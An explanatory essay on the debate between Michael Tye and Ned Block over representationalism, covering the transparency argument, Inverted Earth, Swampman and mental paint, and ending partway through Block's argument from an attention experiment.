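# Michael Tye's transparency argument and his debate with Ned Block over representationalism

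## What do Tye and Block disagree about, and what does transparency show?

The philosophers of mind Michael Tye, of the University of Texas at Austin, and Ned Block, of New York University, have argued since the early 1990s about what makes an experience feel the way it does. What it is like to see a ripe tomato differs from what it is like to see a lime or step on a thumbtack. Philosophers call what an experience is like its phenomenal character. Tye and Block agree that experiences have phenomenal character but disagree about what it consists in.

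An experience also has representational content, which means that it presents things as being a certain way. In *The puzzle of transparency*, Tye (2015) explains this in terms of accuracy. An experience as of a red, round thing in front of you is accurate if there is such a thing in front of you, and inaccurate otherwise. An experience has a functional role as well, which consists of its causal relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. For example, seeing a tomato makes you believe that it is there and, if you are hungry, reach for it.

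Tye holds that what an experience represents determines its phenomenal character, a view called representationalism (Block calls it "representationism"). Block is a qualia realist. He accepts that perceptual experiences represent things, but thinks their phenomenal character includes intrinsic, non-representational features that introspection can reveal.

Block separates the question of what makes consciously seeing red differ from consciously seeing green from the question of what makes a conscious perception of green differ from an unconscious one. He locates his dispute with Tye at the first. Tye says the difference between seeing red and seeing green lies in the properties represented, and transparency is his main evidence. Block rejects the reduction of phenomenal character to the redness of tomatoes or to the representation of redness. But in *Attention and Mental Paint* (2010) he is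 open to a scientific reduction of it to biological properties of the brain, on the model of water and H2O, so the dispute is not over whether the mind is physical. The properties represented cannot answer the second question, because much representation is unconscious. Tye told the interviewer Richard Marshall, for example, that early vision represents light intensity and wavelength at the retina without any experience of them. He answers the second question functionally, saying that a conscious perceptual state is poised, that is, available to make a direct difference to what its subject believes, wants and decides.

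### The transparency thesis

Transparency is the claim that introspecting an experience makes us aware only of the qualities it presents, not of qualities of the experience itself. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that when we examine a sensation of blue "we look through it and see nothing but the blue". But he soon added that we can pick out the other element of the sensation if we look hard enough and know that there is something to look for. This qualification makes Moore an awkward precedent for Tye, and so does his defence of sense-data, which Stoljar (2004) points out in *The Argument from Diaphanousness*. Sense-data are mental objects that, on many accounts, have exactly the qualities Tye wants to eliminate.

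Harman (1990), in *The intrinsic quality of experience*, used this observation to defend functionalism, the view that functional role makes a mental state what it is, and with it the computer model of the mind. One standard objection was that we are directly aware of intrinsic features of our experience, which no functional account can capture. Harman replied that the objectors had confused properties of the experience with properties of its object. His example is Eloise, who looks at a tree and experiences every colour as a feature of the tree or its surroundings. He predicted that if you try to turn your attention to your own experience of a tree, you will find only more features of the tree.

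In an example from 1992, Tye describes standing on a beach in Santa Barbara, transfixed by the blue of the Pacific. He asked himself whether he was delighting in a quality of his visual experience, and decided that he was instead delighting in a shade of blue.

Tye's mature statement of transparency is *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism* (2014). He claims that when we introspect in normal perception, we are aware of, and can attend to, only external features such as the colours and shapes of surfaces. On his view, we are not aware of the visual experience or any of its features, and we cannot attend to its features either. Harman had limited his claim to intrinsic features of experience, but Tye extends it to all features. Tye also drops a qualification from some of his own earlier work, where he said only that we are not *directly* aware of our experiences.

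Stoljar finds this incredible, and writes that surely everyone can agree that introspection makes us aware of our experiences. Tye answers with a distinction, which he credits to Fred Dretske, between awareness of a thing and awareness that something is so. In his example, he is sitting in the kitchen, facing away from the oven, when he hears the timer ding and becomes aware that the muffins are cooked. He is aware of the timer and its dinging, but not of the muffins, the oven, or the property of being cooked. In the same way, Tye argues, introspection makes him aware that he is having an experience of blue, but the only quality he is aware of is blue.

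Stoljar's test case is a person who can visualise a scene that matches in every detail the one she now sees. She could still tell by introspection whether she was seeing or imagining, so Stoljar infers that she must be aware of the experience as well as its objects. Tye can reply that she is only aware *that* she is seeing. Stoljar himself supplies a functional difference she could use to tell, which is that seeing inclines her to believe and imagining does not. But in the kitchen example, the ding explains how Tye knows about the muffins. Awareness of the scene cannot explain in the same way how the visualiser knows that she is seeing it, because the scene is the same in both cases. The distinction therefore removes the apparent absurdity but leaves this self-knowledge unexplained.

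### The argument from attention

If introspection never makes us aware of features of experience, qualia realism is false. Tye gives the argument in that short form, but he prefers a longer one that starts from attention. The obvious version fails. Suppose the only premise is that we cannot attend to the qualities of our experiences. A realist will answer that we can, because we can think about them in a focused way, and focused thinking is a kind of attending. Tye therefore ties attention to awareness:

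1. If introspection makes us aware of a visual experience or any of its qualities, then in normal cases we can attend to one or more of these directly on the basis of that awareness.
2. We cannot do so.
3. So, in normal cases, introspection does not make us aware of the experience or its qualities.
4. So qualia realism is false.

Premise 1 rests on a test for awareness. If someone is aware of a thing, that awareness enables her at least to ask "What's that?" about it. A viewer who sees something moving behind distorting glass can ask this even though she has no idea what the thing is. Someone staring at a tree trunk cannot ask it about a perfectly camouflaged moth there, and intuitively she is not aware of the moth. Asking the question normally takes attention, so in normal circumstances, if we cannot attend to a thing, we are not aware of it.

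Tye supports premise 2 with an exercise. If an apple and a banana are on a table in front of you, you can easily shift your attention from one to the other. Tye then asks you to shift it from the apple to your experience of the apple. He reports that when he tries, nothing changes, except perhaps that he notices something new about the apple.

Block had already objected to this approach in 1990. He wrote that looking at a blue wall is easy, but that it is a "highly theoretical question" whether, in looking, one is aware of intrinsic properties of one's experience. He considered it an error in philosophical method to settle that question by introspection alone. Tye replies, "It seems pretty easy to me". He says that the only theoretical element is the word "intrinsic", which his version doesn't use.

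He is right about the word, but the argument still relies on plenty of theory. *Seeing through Transparency* (Bordini 2022) reports Laura Gow's point that introspection can establish that the properties we are aware of all *seem* to be outside us, but not that they *are*. Getting from the first claim to the second takes another premise. Averill and Gottlieb, in *Two Theories of Transparency*, find it in Tye's 2002 work, where he argues that ordinary visual experience would be massively in error if the qualities we seem to find on objects were really qualities of the experience. Tye thinks such error is incredible. Projectivists about colour accept it, since they hold that colours belong to experiences and that we mistakenly see them as belonging to things. Tye replies that an experience of blue is not itself blue, which is plausible, but he did not learn it by introspecting. Block's complaint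 therefore holds against anyone who rests the case on introspection alone. Stoljar replies that nobody needs to do that, because introspection supplies the first step of the argument and theory supplies the rest. That is a fair reply, but the theory then has to be one that an opponent could accept.

Block's second objection, from 2001, concerns premise 1. He grants that concentrating on one's experience of a tomato just means attending more closely to the tomato's redness, but denies that this tells us anything about awareness. People deep in conversation might raise their voices over a jackhammer outside without noticing the noise until someone mentions it, and then realise that they were aware of it all along. Perhaps we are also aware of our experiences without attending to them.

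Tye agrees that the talkers are aware of the jackhammer without attending to it. But premise 1 requires only that people *can* attend to what they are aware of, and the talkers can attend to the noise whenever they like. By contrast, if premise 2 is true, nobody can attend to an experience. Tye's reply is good, because Block needs a case in which people are aware of something they can't attend to.

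A better objection is that introspection may not work like perception, which is how we know about moths and jackhammers. Stoljar argues that a realist should claim only that we are aware *that* our experience has a certain character, and that we don't learn this through some other fact. When he looks at the filing cabinet in his office, he knows directly that it is there. Someone might know the character of her experience just as directly while all her attention was on the cabinet. Such a realist can accept premise 2 without giving up any of her view. Tye's argument counts against realists who make the stronger claim that introspection makes us aware of qualia roughly as sight makes us aware of colours. Block's comparison with the jackhammer suggests that he makes this stronger claim.

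Kind (2003) disputes premise 2. In *What's So Transparent About Transparency?*, she argues that experience is not transparent in the way representationalism requires. She accepts only weak transparency, on which attending directly to one's experience is difficult but not impossible. She compares experience to the window by her desk. She finds it hard not to look straight through it to her neighbour's roof, but she can focus on the pane if she angles her head or the light is right. Tye replies that window glass is only *nearly* transparent, because it reflects some light. He says experiences are like a perfectly transparent material, which would be invisible.

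This removes the window as evidence for weak transparency but provides none for strong transparency, and Tye and Kind report opposite results when they try to attend to their experiences. Loar (2003) makes things harder for Tye in *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*. He grants that normal visual experience is transparent but maintains that we can still discern qualia directly through an unusual, reflective kind of attention. One case of directly discerning qualia would be enough for the realist, so unusual cases matter a good deal. Block's positive case for "mental paint" includes such cases, for example what people notice with their eyes closed in daylight.

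### From transparency to representationalism

Even if the argument from attention succeeds, it shows only that phenomenal character does not consist of introspectible qualities of experience. Representationalism is a further claim, as Tye acknowledges. If transparency extends to illusion and hallucination, then the qualities we find in introspection are never qualities of the experience. Tye calls it a "plausible hypothesis" that they are qualities the experience represents. Since we are aware of no others, he takes it as a further plausible hypothesis that they fix the experience's phenomenal character.

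Someone could resist the argument at either point. Naïve realists hold that in ordinary seeing the objects and colours themselves make up the phenomenal character, with no representation in between. Alternatively, a feature of an experience might contribute to what the experience is like without being introspectible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) states the premise that would rule out this second possibility, that any relevant mental property of a perceptual state, beyond its representational ones, must be introspectible. Finding only the tree's features when you look at a tree is no evidence for this premise.

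Hallucination is where the hypothesis of representation is most useful, since there is no tomato in front of the hallucinator for the redness to belong to. Tye says that she is aware of a redness that nothing there has. Charles Siewert objects that one cannot attend to what is not there. In reply Tye adapts Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary's cousin leaves a similar room and hallucinates something red next to something orange and something green. She learns from this that red is more like orange than like green, and it is hard to see how she could unless she were aware of the three colours. Nor, Tye thinks, is there any mystery in representing a property that nothing has. A speedometer can read 60 mph while the car is disconnected from its wheels, because under normal conditions it gives that reading when, and because, the car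 is going at 60. (Block aims his Inverted Earth thought experiment at this sort of account of representation.)

Tye has a more pressing reason to go beyond the negative result. If phenomenal character is a quality of the experience, and we cannot attend to any quality of the experience, then what it is like to see an apple is hidden from the person seeing it. In the 2015 essay, he treats this conclusion as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. One way to avoid it is to deny that phenomenal character is a quality of the experience, and in 2014 he gave what he presents as a deductive argument for this denial.

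Tye takes the argument's starting point from Martine Nida-Rümelin, an opponent of transparency. Someone studies the sky, wondering whether its blue is slightly reddish or slightly greenish. In a single act of attention, she attends both to the colour the sky appears to have and to an aspect of the phenomenal character of her experience. Tye accepts this, but argues that if there were a colour quale, her act would have two objects, the colour of the sky and the quale of the experience. The sky and the experience share no parts, and when one act of attention takes in qualities of two such things, the subject can narrow it to either quality and ignore the other. Nobody can attend to the phenomenal character while ignoring the colour, so Tye concludes that there is no quale and that she attends only to the colour. Since she is attending to the phenomenal character, he identifies it with the colour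 she experiences, which is also the colour her experience represents.

The premise about narrowing is the weak point. It is true of the colour of the apple and the shape of the banana, but Siewert, in a passage that Bordini quotes, denies that attending to experience is like that. He says you can turn from one visible thing to another and ignore the first, but you cannot attend to how a thing looks by turning away from the thing. Murat Aydede similarly holds that if experiences have intrinsic qualities, it seems impossible to focus on those qualities without also focusing on the qualities that the experiences present. On such a view there can be two qualities, and we should expect to be unable to narrow our attention to the quality of the experience alone, because we can attend to it only by attending to the colour.

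The failure is also one-way, since a realist can say that we attend to the sky's colour and ignore the quale whenever we look at the sky without introspecting. Tye rules this out by stating that we cannot attend to one quality by attending to another that belongs to a wholly separate thing. He gives no argument for this premise, which Nida-Rümelin, Siewert and Aydede deny. His deduction depends on it, and his opponents have no reason to grant it.

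### From PANIC to properties

Before Tye identified phenomenal character with a colour, he identified it with a kind of content. In *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995) he called this content PANIC: poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content. "Poised" is the functional condition Tye uses to answer Block's second question. The content is abstract because it includes no particular object. The experience represents that *something* red and round is there, so seeing a tomato and hallucinating one can have the same content. The content is nonconceptual because the subject needs no concept of what she sees, and "intentional" means representational.

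Around 2009 he replaced this with property representationalism, on which phenomenal character is the complex of properties that an experience represents. (He changed his view again in 2021.) Phenomenal character must be a complex rather than a list because it depends on how the properties are combined. An experience of a red square to the left of a green triangle clearly feels different from one of a red triangle to the left of a green square, though both involve the same colours, shapes and spatial relation.

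Tye says he made the change because the older identity no longer seemed to him to fit well with transparency. On his account of awareness, when we introspect we come across blue, not a content, which is a condition that the world may or may not meet. We are aware of the content of an experience in the way we are aware of the content of a thought, by being aware of a fact. Someone who thinks that 7 is her lucky number, for example, can be aware *that* she is thinking it. If phenomenal character is what we are aware of in introspection, and that is a quality, then a content is the wrong kind of thing to be phenomenal character. Anyone who doubts the strong transparency thesis can doubt this step for the same reason.

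Tye soon had a second reason, which depends more on the theory of content. Suppose he sees a particular tomato and calls it Tom. He argues that the accuracy of his experience depends on Tom, and not just on there being some red, round thing in front of him. From about 2010 he therefore took the content to be the set of possible worlds in which Tom is red, round and bulgy. If he hallucinates a tomato, the name "Tom" refers to nothing, so the set is empty. The set is also empty if he hallucinates a lime. The two hallucinations then have the same content but different phenomenal characters, so content cannot fix phenomenal character, though the properties represented still can. This difficulty does not arise for the abstract contents of the 1995 account, on which the two hallucinations differ in content.

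Tye kept the poise condition through these changes. On his 2009 theory, a state has phenomenal character only if it is suitably poised and nonconceptually represents a complex of properties. Averill and Gottlieb observe that Tye did not derive the poise condition from transparency, and it is hard to see how he could have. If redness is a property of tomatoes, unconscious states can represent it too, and attending to the tomato will not reveal what makes one representation of its redness conscious and another not.

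## Does Inverted Earth show that experience can stay the same while its content changes?

Tye links what an experience is like to what it represents, so a case in which one changes without the other would refute his view. Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) describes what he takes to be such a case. Inverted Earth is a planet just like ours except in two respects. Everything there has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow, grass is red and ripe tomatoes are green. The inhabitants' colour words are also inverted, so they call their yellow sky "blue" and mean yellow by it.

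In Block's story, which he tells about "you", scientists knock a woman out one night. They put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change her body's pigments so that the colour of her feet won't shock her, and take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces a counterpart who has led a matching life. When she wakes, she notices no difference, because the lenses cancel the inverted colours. She remarks that the sky is blue today, and her neighbours agree.

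At first she is wrong about the sky. Block thinks this changes as she settles in, and he supports this with an analogy from Martin Davies. Someone who can recognise Margaret Thatcher moves to a planet where Thatcher has a twin. When he first says "That's MT" of the twin, he is mistaken, but after enough years his judgements are about the twin, and they are right. Similarly, if the traveller was 15 when she arrived, 50 years later she uses "red" to mean green, as the locals do. In Block's 1996 version, and again in "Mental Paint" (2003), the traveller knows where she is and chooses to speak the local language. Bartlett, in *On the Correct Treatment of Inverted Earth* (2008), explains that Block did this to avoid the complaint that someone who thinks she is still at home cannot have decided to adopt her new community's usage.

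Block is relying here on externalism about content, the view of Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and linguistic community. In Putnam's example, a different liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes of Twin Earth, and people there mean XYZ by "water" even if nothing in their heads distinguishes them from us. Block extends this to experience. On his account, this is what happens when the traveller looks at the sky:

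| | First day on Inverted Earth | Decades later |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the sky | yellow | yellow |
| Word she uses for it | "blue" | "blue" |
| What her inner state tracks | blue, as it did on Earth | yellow |
| What she believes | that the sky is blue (false) | that the sky is yellow (true) |
| What seeing the sky is like for her | the same as on Earth | the same as on Earth |

The argument against Tye then runs as follows:

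1. An experience represents whatever causes it, and varies with it, under normal conditions. (This is a tracking theory of content.)
2. After decades on Inverted Earth, conditions there, lenses included, are normal for the traveller.
3. So her experience of the sky, which used to represent blue, now represents yellow.
4. What it is like for her to see the sky has not changed.
5. So two experiences can have the same phenomenal character and different contents.

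This conclusion is enough to refute any theory that identifies phenomenal character with what an experience represents, as Tye's theories do. Tye pointed out in 2003 that it does not refute the weaker claim that experiences with the same content must have the same character. Macpherson (2005) extends the argument to that claim in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*. When the traveller lived on Earth, her experiences of bananas represented yellow. Her experience of the sky now represents yellow too, but it still feels the way seeing a blue sky felt, so it has the same content as those earlier experiences of bananas and a different character.

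The argument depends mainly on premise 2. A tracking theory doesn't by itself specify which conditions are normal. If "normal" means usual for this person, premise 2 is true and the content shifts. If it means the conditions for which her visual system evolved, premise 2 is false, and her experience keeps representing blue however long she stays. Premise 4 is based instead on her noticing no change. Tye has explored denying each premise at different times.

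### Why Block prefers this case to the inverted spectrum

Philosophers had long discussed a similar case, the inverted spectrum. In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men call violets "blue" and sort flowers equally well. In the version that critics of representationalism use, both men's experiences also represent violets as blue, and only the phenomenal character, or what it is like to see them, differs. Inverted Earth is the reverse case, in which the content changes while the phenomenal character stays the same.

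The functional role also changes if it is what Block calls a "long-arm" role, one that includes things in the world, such as blue or yellow skies, as inputs and outputs. "Short-arm" roles stop at the skin. The traveller's short-arm roles never change, so Inverted Earth is no objection to a functionalist who appeals only to those.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes two difficulties for the inverted spectrum. First, human colour space is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and we can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so an inverted person's behaviour would reveal the inversion. Second, a sceptic can challenge the usual argument that inversion is possible. In that argument, someone's colours invert overnight. She relearns how to apply colour words, then loses her memory of how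 things used to look, and ends up behaving like anyone else. The sceptic can say that by then her experiences have returned to normal too.

Inverted Earth avoids the second difficulty, because the traveller has nothing to relearn and doesn't need amnesia. It still faces the first, since lenses for human eyes would have to turn light yellows into dark blues without anyone noticing. Block answers that there could be people much like us whose colour vision isn't asymmetrical in this way, and that a functionalist can hardly say that our experiences are functional states but theirs are not. That may be right, but the same answer would defend the inverted spectrum equally well.

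### Could her experience change without her noticing?

A representationalist who accepts that the content shifts has to reject premise 4 and say that the sky comes to look yellow to the traveller, as bananas did on Earth. Tye and William Lycan, another representationalist, appeal to memory to explain why the traveller doesn't notice the change. If the contents of her memories also depend on her present surroundings, they shift too. Decades later she remembers Earth's sky as yellow, compares it with the yellow sky above her, and wrongly concludes that nothing has changed.

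Block called this reply "a bit pathetic", because it defends externalism about the character of experience by assuming externalism about the character of remembered experience. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, thinks the reply is legitimate, because Block asks how the traveller could make such a large mistake if representationalism were true, and an answer can therefore assume that it is true. Bain adds that Block should already accept that the traveller misremembers the *content* of her earlier experiences.

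Bartlett objects that this leaves the representationalist with no reason to believe that the experience changes. He points out that Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to illustrate representationalism. In Harman's version, someone on Inverted Earth has adapted to inverting lenses, and her experience has the same physical basis as that of a person on Earth looking at a blue sky. Harman says that the sky nevertheless looks orange to her. Few people find this as plausible as Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth, which won people over to externalism about thought. Even Burge wrote that representationalism "has long seemed to me to resist belief". So Bartlett puts the burden on the representationalist to show that the traveller's experience would change. The memory reply shows only that she wouldn't notice the change if it happened.

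Tye also cites evidence that recalling an image is more like making a sketch than pulling out a stored photograph, and Lycan suggests that the change is too gradual to notice. Bartlett replies that this shows at most that the traveller *might* not notice. He imagines Kay, whose visual system has been surgically upgraded so that she can detect the slow change. If Kay says that tomatoes look different from how they used to, something in her body must have caused her to say it. An opponent can then explain the change in her experience by that bodily change, without appealing to externalism.

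Bain and Bartlett can both be right, because they judge the memory reply by different standards. If Block means to refute representationalism, explaining the traveller's mistake is enough to answer him, but it gives nobody a reason to become a representationalist. Bartlett goes too far if he thinks that reason must come from intuitions about Inverted Earth or similar cases. It could also come from an independent argument for representationalism, combined with an independent argument that the content shifts. Tye's independent argument for representationalism is the one from transparency, so the memory reply is only as convincing as that argument.

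Tye gave up on this line for a different reason. Nobody thinks the traveller's state could switch from tracking blue to tracking yellow in an instant, so there must be a transition, and Tye could not say how the sky would look to her during it. It couldn't look green or red, because her state never tracks those colours. Her state might represent "blue or yellow", but it is unclear what that would be like. Bain answers that "looks blue to her" may be vague, just as "bald" is. During the transition, it would be neither definitely true nor definitely false that the sky looks blue to her, and the same would go for yellow. This is more plausible for the content of her experience than for its character, because it is hard to believe that there is no definite fact about what looking straight at the sky is like for her.

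Macpherson adds a frequent flyer who shuttles quickly between the planets, wears the lenses only on Inverted Earth, and constantly visualises the sky she has just left. If her experiences represent blue on one planet and yellow on the other, her mental image must change colour during the trip without her noticing, even though she is thinking about nothing else. Tye himself held that phenomenal character cannot change unnoticeably within a single setting. Bain replies that her memory of the image also changes, as does any memory of that memory. This is consistent, but it makes her wrong about something she was thinking about a moment ago. The memory reply was meant to explain a mistake about events decades in the past, and it is much less believable here.

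### Could the content stay the same?

The alternative is to deny premise 2. Fred Dretske did this in 1995 with a teleological theory of content, on which an experience represents what natural selection designed that kind of state to indicate. Tye explains the idea to Marshall with the example of a speedometer. A pointer at "60 mph" represents that speed because of the instrument's original design, and would still do so if someone used the speedometer for another purpose. Likewise, evolution designed one of our visual states to track blue. On Inverted Earth, yellow things usually cause that state in the traveller, but it still represents blue. The sky there looks blue to her for the rest of her life, and her experience of it is always inaccurate. Content and character both stay the same, so Inverted Earth on its own is no problem for this kind of representationalist.

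The teleological theory faces a problem with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being produced by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so natural selection did not design any of his states to indicate anything. On the teleological theory, his states therefore represent nothing, and if phenomenal character is a matter of what a state represents, he has no experiences. He would wince and say "ouch" if he stepped on a thumbtack, but he would feel nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers, which found that this case was the most important factor keeping them from accepting teleological theories of content.

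Tye has answered the Inverted Earth argument in three ways. Speaks (2009) reports in *Inverted earth* that in 1995 Tye held a mixed view, on which evolutionary history fixed the content of experience for creatures like us, while for Swampman the content might be whatever normally causes his states in his present surroundings. Block replied in his 1998 review of Tye's book that Swampman could travel to Inverted Earth. The content of Swampman's experiences would then change with his surroundings, so the original argument would apply to him.

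In *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), Tye stopped appealing to history to determine what a state represents. He proposed instead that a state represents that something is so if, under optimal conditions, the subject would be in that state if and only if, and because, it is so. Inverting lenses make conditions less than optimal, so the traveller's state represents the colour it would track without them, which is blue, whether the traveller is a human or a swamp duplicate.

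Speaks asks whether this can cover a duplicate who materialises on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in place. An example of Bain's shows the difficulty. He imagines a species much like us whose corneas evolved with an extra layer, atom-for-atom identical to an inverting lens. The layer is part of a healthy eye, while the traveller's lens is an interference, because the layer evolved and the lens was inserted. A creature that has just appeared with the layer in its eyes has neither history, so it is unclear which conditions are optimal for it.

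Tye later accepted the conclusion he had been trying to avoid, that Swampman has no experiences. "I now think that Dretske was right", he told Marshall. He compares experiences to eyes. Ruth Millikan says that Swampman has no eyes, since an eye is an organ that exists because of what such organs did for an animal's ancestors. Swampman has something just as useful in their place, and Tye says that a state functionally just like an experience could likewise help him get around. He attributes the intuition that Swampman must feel what his human double feels to a "Cartesian, internalist picture of the mind".

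The comparison with eyes makes the conclusion sound milder than it is, because whether stepping on a thumbtack hurts Swampman doesn't depend on how we use a word. If his eye-like organs do everything that eyes do, denying that they are eyes is mostly a decision about how to use the word "eye".

Block presses this point with another case in his 1998 review. He grants that it is debatable whether Swampman's states have content, but asks us to imagine that Swampman and a Swampwoman have a child. Block expects any reasonable person to accept that this Swampchild has experiences, for example when he talks to himself in his head. If Block is right, we can be confident that Swampchild has experiences while still being unsure whether anyone in the family has states that represent anything. That doesn't strictly prove that experience can exist without content, since we can be sure of one thing and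 unsure of another that it depends on. Still, the case shows an awkward consequence of Tye's final position. If Swampman's descendants kept breeding, natural selection would eventually give their visual states a function, and experience would begin in some generation even if its members were built exactly like their parents.

### Does the traveller know how the sky looks to her?

Macpherson argues that even if Swampman were no problem, keeping the content of experience constant would conflict with standard externalism about thought. Dretske and Tye both accepted, for Putnam's and Burge's reasons, that the traveller's *beliefs* change on Inverted Earth. Suppose that after forty years someone asks her how the sky looks to her. She says "blue", and by "blue" she now means yellow. So she believes that the sky looks yellow to her, when it looks blue. People do make mistakes about their own experiences,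 but she would be badly wrong about every colour she sees, every day.

One response is that the traveller isn't directly describing her experience. Perhaps she means only that it is like her other experiences that are typically caused by things she now calls "blue", which is true. Macpherson replies by imagining a room in which every object cycles through the colours of the rainbow while a succession of lenses compensates, so that a ripe tomato always looks red to the woman inside. She stays in radio contact with us and so still speaks our language, and it seems she can correctly tell us that the tomato looks red. But after she has been in the room long enough, red things no longer typically cause that experience, so what she says is false on the proposed reading.

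Another reply is that beliefs about colour take their content from experience. If the traveller's experience continues to represent blue, so do her word "blue" and the beliefs she expresses with it. She is wrong about the sky's colour but right about how it looks to her. Macpherson grants that this reply works, but thinks it requires rejecting the traditional externalism of Putnam and Burge in a "potentially radical" way.

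That overstates the problem. Speaks points out that traditional externalists claimed only that *some* contents depend on things outside the thinker, not that all do. Bain would apply the new account to colour concepts and keep Putnam's account of "water". His independent reason for treating them differently is that there could be fake water, a liquid that fools us even in the best conditions for seeing it, but there could not be fake red things in that sense. He also notes that giving up representationalism would not help, because anyone who says that the traveller's thoughts change while the content of her experience stays the same must accept that she is wrong about what colour the sky looks, whatever their view of phenomenal character.

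So Macpherson's argument defeats the combination of views Tye held in 2000, but Tye could keep his representationalism by changing his account of colour concepts. He would then have to say that the traveller has never meant by "blue" what her neighbours mean, even after fifty years of agreeing with them that the sky is "blue".

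## Is there mental paint that representation leaves out?

The Inverted Earth argument relies on an imaginary planet and a disputed theory of content. Block also argues from experiences people actually have, which he thinks contain something that representation leaves out. He calls it mental paint, a phrase he takes from Harman, who denies that there is any such thing. Someone looking at a painting of a red barn can attend to either the pigment on the canvas or the barn it depicts. Block thinks that when you look at a tomato, a quality of your experience represents the tomato's redness, much as the pigment represents the barn's. Tye thinks the tomato's redness is the only quality there to notice.

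Block separates the features of experience that do the representing from any features that represent nothing. He called the second kind "mental latex" in 1996 and "mental oil" in 2003, after the oil that carries the pigment in paint but depicts nothing. If there is any mental oil, it is hard to see how an experience's content could determine everything about what having it is like. Features that do represent are harder to use against Tye, because he can say that they always accompany content. Block has to show that they can vary independently of content, or that content doesn't determine them.

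Block is not a dualist about mental paint, and he doesn't think anything in your head turns red when you see a tomato. He allows that mental paint may be a relational property of the nervous system and may have a representational side. This commits him to less than the qualia realism Tye attacks, which holds that qualia are intrinsic and non-representational.

### Orgasm, pain and closed eyes

Bodily sensations are the most likely place to find mental oil. In a passage quoted in Speaks's *Global intentionalism and bodily sensations* (2009), Block tells representationalists to "put up or shut up" and say what an orgasm represents. Tye answers that it represents, in part, that something very pleasing is happening "down there" and that the pleasingness rises and falls. Block objects that he can think an orgasm is occurring without anything impressive happening to him. He adds that he can also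 perceive that his partner is having a very pleasing experience down there that changes in intensity, but he vastly prefers his own.

Speaks sympathises with Block but finds it unclear what Block's argument is. The comparison with thought works only against someone who holds that a thought and a sensation with the same content must feel the same. Tye can avoid this, because he requires the content to be nonconceptual. Block's experience of his partner's orgasm is a better comparison, since it is a perception rather than a thought. Block says that its content differs only slightly from that of having an orgasm himself, in the location and in whose orgasm it is, and asks how that could matter so much. But Speaks asks why a small difference in content couldn't make a large difference in phenomenal character, and why the difference between oneself and someone else should count as small. Tye could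 add that you learn much less about what is going on in someone's body by watching her than you learn about your own through bodily sensation.

Tye's use of "pleasing" is a bigger problem for his account. If a pleasing event is one that causes pleasure, he has described the content in terms of the feeling he wanted to explain.

Tye gives a more detailed account of pain in *Another Look at Representationalism About Pain*, where he proposes that pains represent tissue damage at some place in the body. A throbbing pain represents a rapidly pulsing disorder, and a pricking pain represents sudden damage to a tiny area at or just below the surface. On this view, someone with phantom leg pain hallucinates a leg, and someone whose heart trouble makes her left arm hurt has an illusion about her arm.

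Tye also uses this account to solve a puzzle about location. If your fingertip hurts and you put it in your mouth, the pain is in your fingertip and your fingertip is in your mouth, but you don't have a pain in your mouth. Block and Frank Jackson had asked how this is possible if "in" has its ordinary spatial sense. Tye answers that your experience represents damage in the fingertip, and moving the finger doesn't make the experience represent damage in the mouth. Similarly, you can seem to see a triangle inside a circle without seeming to see the triangle inside the larger square that in fact surrounds the circle.

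This is good evidence that pains represent something, but Block already allowed in 1996 that they represent a location, while denying that this had anything to do with their distinctive feel. Speaks also points out that pain is unlike sight, because a tomato can be red when nobody sees it, but damage nobody feels is not a pain. Tye replies that we call damage "pain" only insofar as an experience represents it.

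The unpleasantness of pain is harder to explain. Some patients who have had connections in their frontal lobes cut to relieve severe pain report that they still have the pain but no longer mind it. Tye accepts that pain has separate sensory and emotional components. The sensory component plausibly represents damage. To explain the emotional one, Tye and Brian Cutter later proposed that pain also represents the damage as bad for us. But a dentist's X-ray can make you represent a decayed tooth as bad for you without making it hurt. Tye has to say that pain represents the badness nonconceptually, and in a state poised to affect what you want and do. Much of the explanation then depends on the state's functional role.

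Block's other case is visual. He wrote in 2001 that if you close your eyes in daylight, you may find it easy to attend to aspects of your experience. He doubted that transparency would be so popular if all visual experience were like that. Tye replies that you are aware of qualities that your experience represents, though perhaps nothing has them. This is consistent with his account of hallucination. But a drifting patch of orange that belongs to no object would presumably seem the same whether it was a represented quality or a quality of your experience, so introspection does little to support Tye's reply.

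Stoljar adds that even if Block is right about such cases, they have no bearing on ordinary colour vision. It would be odd to believe in qualia but hold that they occur only when people close their eyes or reach sexual climax. Even one exception would still refute Tye, who wants representationalism to cover every experience, but Block needs a different argument for mental paint in seeing a tomato.

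### The experiment on attention

He supplies one in his 2010 argument, using an experiment that Marisa Carrasco, Sam Ling and Sarah Read published in 2004. They showed people Gabor patches, small patches of light and dark stripes. A patch's contrast is roughly the difference in brightness between its light and dark stripes, relative to its average brightness.

Participants kept their eyes on a central point. After half a second a dot could appear on the left, on the right or in the centre. The experimenters told them to ignore it, but a sudden dot draws attention involuntarily. Two patches then appeared briefly, one on each side, and participants reported which way the higher-contrast patch was tilted. The experimenters were studying contrast, and asked about tilt to reduce bias.

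When the dot had drawn attention to a patch with 22% contrast, it looked equal to an unattended patch with 28%. At lower contrasts, an attended 6% patch matched one of 8.5%, and a 3.5% patch was invisible unless people attended to it. Block builds the following argument on these results:

1. A 22% patch looks higher in contrast when you attend to it than when you attend to the central point.
2. The patch has not changed, and neither look is an illusion.
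3. If what an experience represents determines how things look, the two experiences represent the patch as having different contrasts.
4. If each represents one precise contrast, at least one of them is wrong, which contradicts premise 2.
5. If each represents a range of contrasts, both can be right, but then the patch should look indeterminate in contrast, and it doesn't.
6. So what an experience represents does not determine how things look.

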